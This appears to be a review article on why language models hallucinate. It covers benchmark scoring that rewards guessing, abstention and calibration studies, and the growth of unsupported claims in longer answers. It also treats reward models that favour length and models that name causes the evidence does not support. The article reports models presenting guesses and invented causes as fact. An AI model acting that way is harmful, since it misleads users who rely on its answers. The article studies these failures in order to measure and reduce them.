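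The Omniscience Index deducts one point for a wrong answer, so it still rewards a guess that is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Most tests have no penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may mark "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers trains the model with the same scoring.

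Two small OpenAI models from 2025 show how far scores can mislead. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, first with the question alone and then with a note saying that only correct answers earn credit. (The figures in the first two rows differ somewhat from those OpenAI published in 2025.)

| Model | Instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
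| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini, but it also gives almost four times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5 mini about −5.

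The note made GPT-5 mini answer almost everything. Its knowledge had not changed, but the share of questions it got wrong rose from 21% to 77%. It answered about 62 more questions in every hundred and got about 6 more right. That is a success rate of around 9% on the extra answers, compared with 43% on those it gave without the note. So without the note, GPT-5 mini had mostly declined the questions it was likely to get wrong.

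A model's hallucination rate therefore depends on when it chooses to answer, and also on how well it can recognise its own errors.

### Scoring a safeguard

It is harder to show that accuracy scores have influenced what developers build. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use these scores to choose data, designs and training methods, so they are unlikely to adopt a safeguard that lowers accuracy. The researchers demonstrated this conflict on SimpleQA with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree.

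The table shows the results without and with the safeguard. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

All four models made fewer errors with the safeguard but also lost accuracy. A developer judged on accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave it out, while one judged on correct minus wrong answers would have a reason to use it. The experiment does not show that any developer has made this choice.

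Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when errors are harmless and abstain when they are harmful. Models generally abstained more when told of a higher penalty, but not enough. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Ordinary users also rarely say how confident an answer needs to be.

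### What abstention costs

A model can follow such a rule only if it can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that models can do this well enough. Their position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, deals with short factual questions answered from memory. They argue that most progress on these questions has come from models knowing more, and little from models becoming better aware of what they don't know.

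The argument rests on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate on average. If it reports 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which answers to withhold. A model discriminates well if it gives correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Published values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

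Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers from a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71. Of every 100 answers, 75 were right and 25 were wrong. Reducing the wrong answers to 5 meant discarding 52% of the right ones, which left 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 questions unanswered. At an AUROC of 0.85, about 28% of the right answers would be lost, and the loss would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

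In the SimpleQA experiment, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made about two-thirds fewer errors and lost about 14% of their correct answers. Cutting errors by the same proportion in the simulation would remove somewhat more than a third of the correct answers. Grok 4 lost 27%, which is closer to the simulated result. The comparison is rough, since it sets real answers against simulated ones, and the safeguard needs three calls to the model for each question. Still, it suggests that comparing two answers separates right from wrong better than the simulated confidence scores did.

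Gemini 4 Argon and the tiny MiniCPM5-1B both have very low hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, so models with very different levels of knowledge can abstain often. A low rate alone doesn't show whether a model has become better at spotting its errors or only more cautious. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 answers 90 of every hundred questions. It could match Gemini 4 Carbon's results by withholding about 26 of those answers, but only if about 17 of the 26 were wrong. Withholding 26 at random would remove only about 6 wrong answers. Yona and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish the whole trade-off between errors and correct answers, rather than a single point on it.

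The two papers differ on how much of the problem better incentives could solve. Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing mainly to training and scoring, and GPT-5 mini's response to one added sentence supports them. Yona and colleagues think that models often lack the information needed to recognise an error, and cite work in which models learned to confess to deliberate safety violations but not to hallucinations. The negative scores under stated penalties fit either view, because a model may misjudge its confidence or fail to act on it. Incentives can determine how confident a model must be before it answers, but how many correct answers it withholds at that threshold depends on how well it can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

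### Answering with a hedge

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should still give answers it is unsure of, but say how sure it is instead of presenting them as facts. They call this faithful uncertainty and treat it as one part of metacognition, the ability to recognise one's own uncertainty and act on it.

To measure it, a researcher asks the same question many times. The model's confidence in an answer is the share of the repeated answers that don't contradict it. Another language model then estimates how likely a reader would think the answer is, judging only by its wording. The smaller the gap between the two, the more faithful the answer:

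faithfulness = 1 − average gap between wording and confidence

Suppose a model gives 1961 as someone's year of birth and contradicts it in four of ten repeated attempts, so its confidence is 0.6. If it writes "She was born in 1961", a reader might put the probability at 1, which gives a faithfulness of 0.6. If it writes "I think it was 1961, but I'm not certain", and the reader puts the probability at 0.6, the faithfulness is 1. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of this measure where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the confidence.

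A hedged answer makes a weaker claim, so it needs less support. But hedging doesn't make the answer more accurate, and a model that repeats the same mistake every time will still be confidently wrong. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such cases honest mistakes, which only better knowledge can fix. Some readers also ignore warnings, so Kalai and colleagues think it may often be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to label it as doubtful.

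### Errors with the evidence in view

The argument about arbitrary facts doesn't explain why a model gives a wrong answer when it knows the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether familiar associations can cause these errors.

Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added a fact to each description that ruled out one of them. Their illustration describes a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. The choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and a model may pick Einstein because it associates him strongly with relativity. The models saw only the two names in one version and full profiles of both scientists in the other. The researchers also asked the models about the relevant fact for each scientist separately.

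| Model | Reasoning | Errors, names only | Knew both facts | Errors when it knew both | Errors with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 0% |
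| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% | 0% |

In six of the eight settings, more than half the errors came on questions where the model had answered both separate questions correctly. In these cases, the model failed to use what it knew, and more reasoning greatly reduced such errors for Claude and DeepSeek. Any reply other than one of the two names counted as an error, including abstaining. Gemini's low rates may be partly due to its role in writing the questions.

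Supplying the profiles removed almost all these errors, but models can still answer wrongly when the prompt contains the evidence they need. A second set of 500 everyday questions stated the deciding condition. In one, an inspector is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. One model recommended walking. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. The questions were designed to trick models, so these rates don't apply to ordinary requests.

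Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a theoretical model in which a language model gives a wrong answer if the association behind it appears sufficiently more often in training than the correct one. The main version of their proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two associations, which comes close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. A looser version lets the prompt shift the balance by a limited amount.

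All the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which contradicts the simplest form of this explanation, that models prefer famous names. Hu and colleagues suspect that more specific associations, such as between a person and an award, are responsible, but they could not check how common these are in the training data because the companies don't publish it.

Two other studies found opposite errors, with models relying too little on context in one and too much in the other. *MWE-ECL* (2026), which tests whether distant context can change how a model reads an ambiguous phrase, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro could retrieve the relevant context 98.9% of the time. But when that context conflicted with the reading the model would otherwise prefer, it chose the right reading in only 80.6% of 175 cases. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gave Qwen and Llama models false context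 on questions they could answer correctly without it. Although the models were free to use their own knowledge, they gave the right answer only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time. A general instruction to trust the context more would help with the first problem and worsen the second.

Penalties for guessing would do little about either kind of error, because the model has the right answer available and needs to choose it rather than abstain. The scoring argument applies better when there isn't enough evidence to settle the answer. OpenAI points out that accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. Accuracy scoring also gives an agent no credit for checking further once it has found a likely answer, which is consistent with the correct but unsupported diagnoses that Kwok and colleagues found in data pipelines.

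## Why do longer answers contain more unsupported claims?

Longer answers contain more unsupported claims partly because they contain more claims of every kind. The share of claims that are unsupported can also rise with length, probably because a model first uses the facts it is most reliable on, then fills the remaining space with ones it is less reliable on. A model writing a long answer can leave out a doubtful detail without anyone noticing, whereas on a single factual question it can avoid guessing only by answering "I don't know". A request for more text makes it harder to leave doubtful details out.

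In an example from *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* by Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), a user asks Grok 4.1 Fast for the smallest planet in the solar system. The model correctly answers Mercury and gives its diameter as 4,879 km. It then adds several more claims, including that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger in diameter than Mercury. This is false and contradicts the model's own figures. Answering only "Mercury" would have avoided the error.

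### The arithmetic of many claims

Suppose an answer contains *n* atomic claims and has a factual precision of *p*. Then:

- expected number of unsupported claims = *n*(1 − *p*)
- chance of at least one unsupported claim = 1 − *p*ⁿ

The second formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one unsupported claim doesn't change the chance of another. At 95% precision, an answer with 10 claims has 0.5 unsupported claims on average and a 40% chance of at least one. An answer with 50 claims has 2.5 on average and a 92% chance of at least one, even though each claim is just as reliable.

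If a more capable model halves its error rate but makes twice as many claims, it produces just as many unsupported ones. Similarly, in HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 made more unsupported claims at high reasoning effort, even though the share of its claims that were unsupported fell slightly.

### Precision at different lengths

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested whether precision itself changes with length. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people, some famous and some obscure, and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words.

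A program split each answer into atomic claims and compared them with a Wikipedia page. If the page didn't support a claim, the program searched Google and counted the claim as an error if the results didn't support it either. Precision fell from about 94.5% to 90.5% for the biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% for the other subjects.

The table applies the two formulas to these results. It assumes 12 claims per 100 words.

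| Subject | Words | Claims | Precision | Expected unsupported claims | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 12 | 94.5% | 0.7 | 49% |
| People | 200 | 24 | 92.2% | 1.9 | 86% |
| People | 500 | 60 | 90.5% | 5.7 | over 99% |
| Other subjects | 100 | 12 | 98.1% | 0.2 | 21% |
| Other subjects | 500 | 60 | 96.9% | 1.9 | 85% |

If precision had stayed at 94.5%, a 500-word biography would have had about 3.3 unsupported claims instead of 5.7. So roughly half of the increase from 0.7 to 5.7 comes from the larger number of claims, and the rest from lower precision.

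The added text is also less reliable than the average for the whole answer. Going from 100 to 200 words adds 12 claims, of which about 1.2 are unsupported, so the second hundred words have a precision of about 90%. By the same calculation, the last three hundred have a precision of about 89%. Most of the decline in precision therefore comes soon after the first hundred words. These estimates are rough because GPT-4o wrote a new biography at each length rather than extending the shorter one.

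The chances in the last column are probably too high, because errors are likely to cluster in the biographies of obscure people. Suppose precision is 99% for half the people and 82% for the other half, which still averages 90.5%. With 60 claims each, about 73% of the biographies would contain at least one unsupported claim, rather than over 99%. The expected number of unsupported claims per biography would still be 5.7.

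### Whether one mistake leads to another

One possible cause of the decline is that early errors lead to later ones. To test this, Zhao and colleagues marked each claim in a biography as 1 if it was unsupported and 0 if it was supported. They then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures whether unsupported claims tend to occur near one another:

*r*ₖ = Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*x*ₜ₊ₖ − *x̄*) / Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)²

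Here *x*ₜ is the mark for claim *t*, *x̄* is the average mark in that biography, and *k* is the distance between the two claims. A value of 0 means that an error in one claim doesn't help predict whether the claim *k* places later is also wrong.

The autocorrelation between neighbouring claims was about 0.1. If 9.5% of all claims are unsupported, the rate is about 19% right after an unsupported claim and 9% right after a supported one. The autocorrelation was close to zero for claims further apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with values of about 0.10 and 0.18 for neighbouring claims. Even this small effect may come partly from splitting sentences into claims, since one mistaken sentence can produce two unsupported claims in a row.

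Zhao and colleagues also planted errors by changing a fact in the first sentence of each biography and having GPT-4o continue from there. In one case, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942, to July 14, 1943.

| Precision | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

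The planted errors had almost no effect on what followed. The continuations were slightly shorter, averaging 58.6 claims instead of 60.4, which may explain the small rise in precision in the last row.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2024) had earlier found that models justified a wrong claim by making further false ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that this research used short questions and answers, and the difference in task may explain the different results. A biography doesn't have to justify a wrong date of birth, and the rest of it can be accurate without contradicting that date. But if a model answers a question wrongly and then has to explain its answer, the explanation will probably contain false reasons. The result for biographies is therefore weak evidence about explanations.

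In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) report that they confirmed snowballing in long answers. They tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from 2025. For each of 600 topics, the models answered five factual questions separately and then answered all five together in response to one longer query.

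In the longer answers, correct facts tended to follow correct ones. Accuracy was 45% after a correct fact and 57% after four correct facts in a row. It was 30% after a wrong fact and 24% after three wrong facts in a row.

These runs could occur even if no answer influenced the next. Half the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, and its answers are otherwise independent. A run of correct answers then suggests that the topic is popular, so the next answer is more likely to be correct too. Accuracy would be about 50% after one correct answer and 60% after four, but about 33% after one wrong answer and 25% after three. All four figures are close to the measured ones. Zhao and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing each claim with the average for its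 own biography, and they found only a weak effect.

### Running out of reliable facts

Accuracy could also fall as a response gets longer because the model has more earlier text to take into account. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies in two parts. The first part covered the person's early life or personal life and varied in length. The second was a 200-word section on the person's career, and the researchers checked only that part.

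The length of the first part made almost no difference to the precision of the career section. As the section on early life grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision went from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the first part covered personal life instead, precision went from 92.49% after about 150 words to 92.79% after about 450.

Zhao and colleagues call the remaining explanation facts exhaustion. A short biography can be limited to the facts a model reproduces most reliably, but a longer one must also include facts it reproduces less reliably. If this explanation is right, 400 words on one part of a person's life should contain more errors than 400 words split between two parts.

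The experiment kept the total number of words on each topic equal. In one version, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words on their career. In the other, it wrote two answers, each with 200 words on early life and 200 on career, and the order of the topics was reversed in the second. Covering both topics in each answer raised precision from 86.0% to 88.3%. For early life and personal life, precision rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. Across all the topic pairs tested, the gain was between 2.25 and 2.86 percentage points.

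The single-topic answers were also less precise than the general 500-word biographies, at 90.5%, even though they were shorter. Precision therefore seems to depend more on how much detail the model has to give on one topic than on how much it writes in total.

This evidence is indirect because Zhao and colleagues could not examine which facts GPT-4o had learned. Obscure details are also harder to confirm with a web search, so the checking program may have rejected more true claims in the longer answers.

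One of their examples doesn't fit the explanation well. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrongly wrote that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. The model had not run out of facts here, because its 100-word biography had dated his term from February 2010.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found many cases in which a model answered a question correctly on its own but not as part of a longer query. In the longer query, accuracy fell from 51% for the first requested fact to 30% for the fifth. Facts exhaustion can't easily explain this, because the query specified the facts, so the model couldn't choose its best-known ones. The researchers suggest that keeping track of several requests makes each fact harder to retrieve. The order of the questions may also contribute, since the model that generated them from Wikipedia articles may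 have put the most prominent facts first.

### Evidence from newer models

Zhao and colleagues ran their main experiments on a single model, and newer models may know enough to write 500 words about most people without running out of reliable facts. The small decline for viruses and other well-documented subjects suggests that more knowledge would help. Studies of newer models have found related effects, but on different tasks.

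*Lost in Stories* (2026) counted contradictions in long fictional stories by models that included Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to length, so longer stories did not have a clearly higher error rate. This is consistent with facts exhaustion, because a model writing fiction can invent new details and doesn't run out of true ones. But a contradiction within a story is a different kind of error from a false statement about the world.

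Length also matters when a model has documents to work from. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model answered each of 50 questions three times from the same retrieved passages, first in one short sentence, then with no guidance on length, then in detail with supporting facts. GPT-5.1 judged how faithful each answer was to the passages. The short answers scored higher than the detailed ones, and the scores differed between the three versions by far more than chance would explain.

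After a statistical adjustment for length, the detailed answers scored higher than the short ones. The short answers therefore had an advantage because they were shorter, not because they followed the passages more closely. This distinction matters when comparing two systems, but a reader who relies on a detailed answer still faces the additional unsupported claims.

A model may also add material when the text it is given is short. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) had models rewrite doctors' replies to patients in a more empathetic tone. Rewrites of replies longer than 600 characters contained about as many facts as the originals, but rewrites of replies shorter than 200 characters contained 1.45 to 1.90 times as many, depending on the model.

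For all but one of the models, precision was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on the short replies than on the long ones. Mistral's fell from 88% to 65%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also added facts to the short replies, but its precision stayed between 90% and 95% at every length, so a model can expand a text without making many unsupported claims.

### Why models write so much

Preference training is part of the reason. In the usual method, people or another model compare pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers will be preferred. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

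This process can favour length for its own sake. Borisov and colleagues describe work by Shen and colleagues (2023), who found that reward models can learn to score longer answers higher even when they aren't more helpful. Language models acting as judges also tend to choose the longer of two answers of similar quality. Someone who compares two answers without checking them will take an invented detail as a sign of thoroughness, just as they would a true one.

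Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models questions that needed no calculation because the answers were already in the text. Models trained on human preferences still wrote long calculations, which often introduced mistakes. GPT-4, used as a judge, tended to prefer long answers even when the long answer was wrong and the short one was right.

Uncertainty may also make answers longer. According to Borisov and colleagues, *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise. The models' wordier answers were often less accurate and showed more signs of uncertainty. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) similarly found that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that length alone can identify hallucinations about as well as some much more complex methods. A difficult question may cause both the error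 and the extra length, so these comparisons don't show that shortening an answer would make it more accurate.

Greater capability does not by itself make a model wordy. Borisov and colleagues built YapBench, a set of 304 requests that need only a very short answer, and tested 76 models on it. Some requests, such as a message containing only the number 42, are too vague to answer, so the model should briefly ask for clarification. Others ask for a single fact or one line of code. For each request, the researchers wrote the shortest adequate answer and counted how many characters each model produced beyond that length.

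The table shows the median number of extra characters for each kind of request and the average of the three medians.

| Model | Vague requests | Single facts | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 139 | 59 | 2 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 483 | 42 | 107 | 211 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 231 | 125 | 644 | 333 |
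| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 196 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest and least capable models in the test, was the briefest overall. GLM-4.5 was the wordiest of all 76 models, but the later GLM-4.7 was the fourth briefest. Claude Opus 4.5 was much briefer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was wordier than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

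Borisov and colleagues conclude that wordiness depends largely on how developers train a model after pretraining. Developers can therefore change it without making the model less capable. YapBench measures only length, and much of the extra text may be true. In another of its examples, several models were asked about the largest planet, answered Jupiter, and then added correct facts about its size.

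### What the extra text is worth

Factual precision doesn't measure how much information an answer gives the reader. At the rate assumed earlier of 12 claims per 100 words, GPT-4o's 100-word biographies contained about 11 supported claims and its 500-word biographies about 54. The extra 400 words added 43 supported claims and 5 unsupported ones. The longer version may well be preferable for someone looking for leads to check, but probably not for someone copying the text into an encyclopedia.

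Some tests therefore also measure recall, the share of the expected information that an answer contains. A model that wrote one well-known fact about each subject would score highly on precision but very poorly on recall. *MAD-Fact* (2025) found that models can be weak on either measure. A recall of about 50% lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, and a precision of 76% lowered QwQ-32B's.

On demanding questions, models that write more can also be more accurate. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) gave models legal research questions and checked whether their answers met every requirement in a marking scheme. Models with longer answers generally did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 between length and accuracy. The marking partly explains this, since a longer answer has more chances to include each required point.

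Capable models happened to write long answers, but the extra length doesn't seem to have caused their higher scores, because a shorter answer could contain what the question required. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest score with answers of about 990 words, among the shortest in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words, while experts averaged 536. Much of the additional text was headings, background law and undisputed points.

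### When a short answer is worse

The clearest evidence against asking for brevity comes from Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questions based on satirical articles. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. There was no such plan, but one model named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the French president and the Italian prime minister.

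The public set has 876 of these questions in English, French and Spanish. Each model received about half of them with neutral instructions and half with instructions to answer briefly. Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when told to be brief, with a drop of up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant difference.

In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own account of the results, Dora (2025) argues that correcting a false assumption takes more words than accepting it. But a correction can be as short as "There is no such plan." The instruction to answer in a few words may instead have suggested that the user wanted a name. A longer answer may also give a model that doesn't reason beforehand a chance to notice the false assumption.

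A judge gave each answer a single verdict instead of counting its claims, so the word "Italy" and several paragraphs about a secret agreement would each have counted as one failure. The scoring also missed some errors when a question was reasonable but the satirical article gave a joke answer, because the model passed with any other answer, even a wrong one.

Zhao and colleagues' results are compatible with Giskard's because a shorter biography of a real person leaves out the details a model is most likely to get wrong, while a shorter answer to a misleading question may leave out the correction.

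All 17 models answered without reasoning first, and Le Jeune and colleagues expected reasoning models to behave differently. A model that reasons first could spot the false assumption and still give a short answer. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports results for newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but no new comparison of brief and neutral instructions. Reasoning models were better than other models at rejecting false claims when users asked about them directly, but no better when users assumed the claims were true.

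## What happens when a model explains something the evidence does not settle?

When the evidence shows that something happened but not why, a model asked to explain it will often name a cause anyway. The explanation usually begins with an accurate description, so a check for false statements may find nothing wrong. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this epistemic overreach, where an explanation implies more than the available evidence can justify, even if nobody can show that any part of it is false. The biographies in the previous section became less reliable as GPT-4o ran out of well-known facts, but here even the first reason a model gives can be unsupported, because the evidence may contain nothing about the cause.

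### How an explanation outruns its evidence

In one of Zhu and colleagues' cases, a student's mood score on 25 October 2019 was 1, below that student's usual level. The student had slept 8.25 hours and walked 10,632 steps, both close to normal. GPT-5-nano correctly reported the low mood and noted that neither sleep nor activity obviously explained it, but then offered broader causal and psychological interpretations anyway.

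The table breaks a made-up explanation of the same day into steps.

| Step | What the explanation adds | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Mood was lower than usual. | The student's mood scores |
| Cause | Stress lowered it. | A report of stress, or a record linking this student's stress to mood |
| Mechanism | Coursework had left no time for friends. | Records of the workload and of time spent with others |
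| State of mind | The student felt isolated and overwhelmed. | The student's own account |

The mood scores support only the first row. Each of the others needs evidence of its own, and each makes the whole explanation less likely to be true. For any two claims A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

Here P(B | A) is the probability of B if A is true. Suppose there is a 40% chance that stress lowered the student's mood. If it did, there is a 50% chance that coursework had crowded out friends. If both are true, there is a 60% chance that the student felt isolated and overwhelmed. Each added step lowers the probability of the whole explanation, from 40% to 20% and then to 12%, although no single step seems far-fetched.

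Readers can still find the fuller version more convincing, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. One reason is that a detailed story makes the observation seem less surprising. If the student was isolated and overwhelmed, we would expect low mood. But the reader needs the probability of the story given low mood, not the probability of low mood given the story.

A story can fit the evidence well and still be unlikely to be true. Suppose the story offered to explain a low mood is true of 50 days in every 1,000, and mood is low on 70% of those days and 15% of the rest. That makes 35 low days when the story is true and about 143 when it isn't, so on any particular low day there is only about a 20% chance that it is true. Zhu and colleagues also cite research which found that people value coherent, causal accounts even when these understate uncertainty.

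### Explaining students' unusual days

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 829 days from StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, three collections of sensor data and self-reports from American college students. On each of these days, a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. If a student's scores follow a normal curve, about one day in six falls that low through ordinary variation, so many of these drops may have had no particular cause.

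Three models explained each day from data on that day and the two before it. The first level of evidence covered activity, sleep and mood. The second added signals such as phone use and conversations, and the third added wider context such as location or the academic calendar. Each model received two prompts at each level, for a total of 14,922 explanations.

Both the open and the bounded prompt included the question of what may have contributed to the unusual day. The bounded prompt added instructions to use only the listed evidence, propose no cause the model could not trace to the data, acknowledge missing data and use cautious wording where evidence was weak. Even the open prompt included a reminder to separate observations from interpretations and flag weak evidence. An ordinary user's question contains no such reminder, so it might produce more overreach.

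Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. The score is the share of questions with the answer "yes":

overreach score = kinds of overreach found / 16

The questions fall into five categories. The last column gives the range of average scores across the three collections with the open prompt.

| Category | Questions | Example of overreach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
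| Causes | 3 | Naming a cause that the data do not support | 0.295–0.394 |
| Confidence | 3 | Presenting speculation as likely or established | 0.232–0.263 |
| Diagnosis | 3 | Inferring an illness or a state of mind | 0.167–0.220 |
| Missing context | 3 | Ignoring gaps in the data | 0.017–0.035 |
| Timing | 4 | Putting events in the wrong order | About 0 |

Unsupported causes were the largest category of overreach in every collection. On StudentLife, they made up about 44% of the overreach found with the open prompt. The models made almost no timing errors. They generally got the order of events right but added a cause that the evidence didn't support.

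The next table gives each model's overall score with the open prompt, followed by its score with the bounded prompt.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |

On StudentLife, GPT-5-nano's explanations contained an average of 3.4 kinds of overreach with the open prompt and 1.3 with the bounded one. The bounded prompt made little difference to Qwen. It reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than overconfident wording.

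Two cases show how differently models can follow the bounded prompt. One student hardly moved all day and slept for nearly 14 hours. Llama's response included a caveat that the reason for the low activity could not be determined conclusively, but it also offered interpretations, and the judge found 5 of the 16 kinds of overreach. Another student also hardly moved and slept for 11.65 hours. GPT-5-nano compared these figures with those from the preceding days without naming a cause, and the judge found none of the 16 kinds.

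In Mohammadi's study, a one-sentence instruction to stay within the material almost eliminated gap-filling. The task here may be harder, because deciding whether a short night's sleep supports a claim about stress takes more judgement than checking whether a document mentions healthcare costs.

The study provides little evidence on whether overreach grows with capability. GPT-5-nano is probably the most capable of the three models and had the highest overreach score with the open prompt, but Qwen had the highest with the bounded one. All three models are small, and Zhu and colleagues decline to rank them. They suggest that Qwen and GPT-5-nano overreached more because they wrote fuller narratives, which gave them more opportunities to exceed the evidence. They did not test this interpretation.

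### What the overreach score measures

The score counts some natural answers as overreach. Both prompts asked what may have contributed to the day, so "stress may have contributed" is a reasonable reply. Zhu and colleagues still count it as overreach if the data contain no evidence of stress, arguing that "hedging is not equivalent to grounding".

This is a strict rule for a hedged claim, but naming only stress implies that the data favour it, when illness, a late party or a faulty sensor may also have contributed. A model could avoid this by listing several possibilities and saying that the data can't distinguish between them, although the judge might mark that answer down too.

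The data for one GLOBEM day listed 25.67 hours of sleep, labelled as unusually poor sleep. A single day can't literally contain that many hours, so a data fault is a realistic possibility. GPT-5-nano called the value abnormal for that student and then offered possible explanations. The judge found 6 of the 16 kinds of overreach in the response, but none of the questions covers whether the model doubted the figure.

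The score also counts kinds of overreach rather than unsupported claims, so an explanation with ten invented causes can get the same score as an explanation with one. A single sentence, such as "Anxiety about coursework clearly kept the student awake", could count as an unsupported cause, a speculative mechanism, an overstated certainty and an unsupported state of mind. An answer that explains nothing can score a perfect 0, while longer explanations have more chances to trigger each question, so length may account for part of the difference between models.

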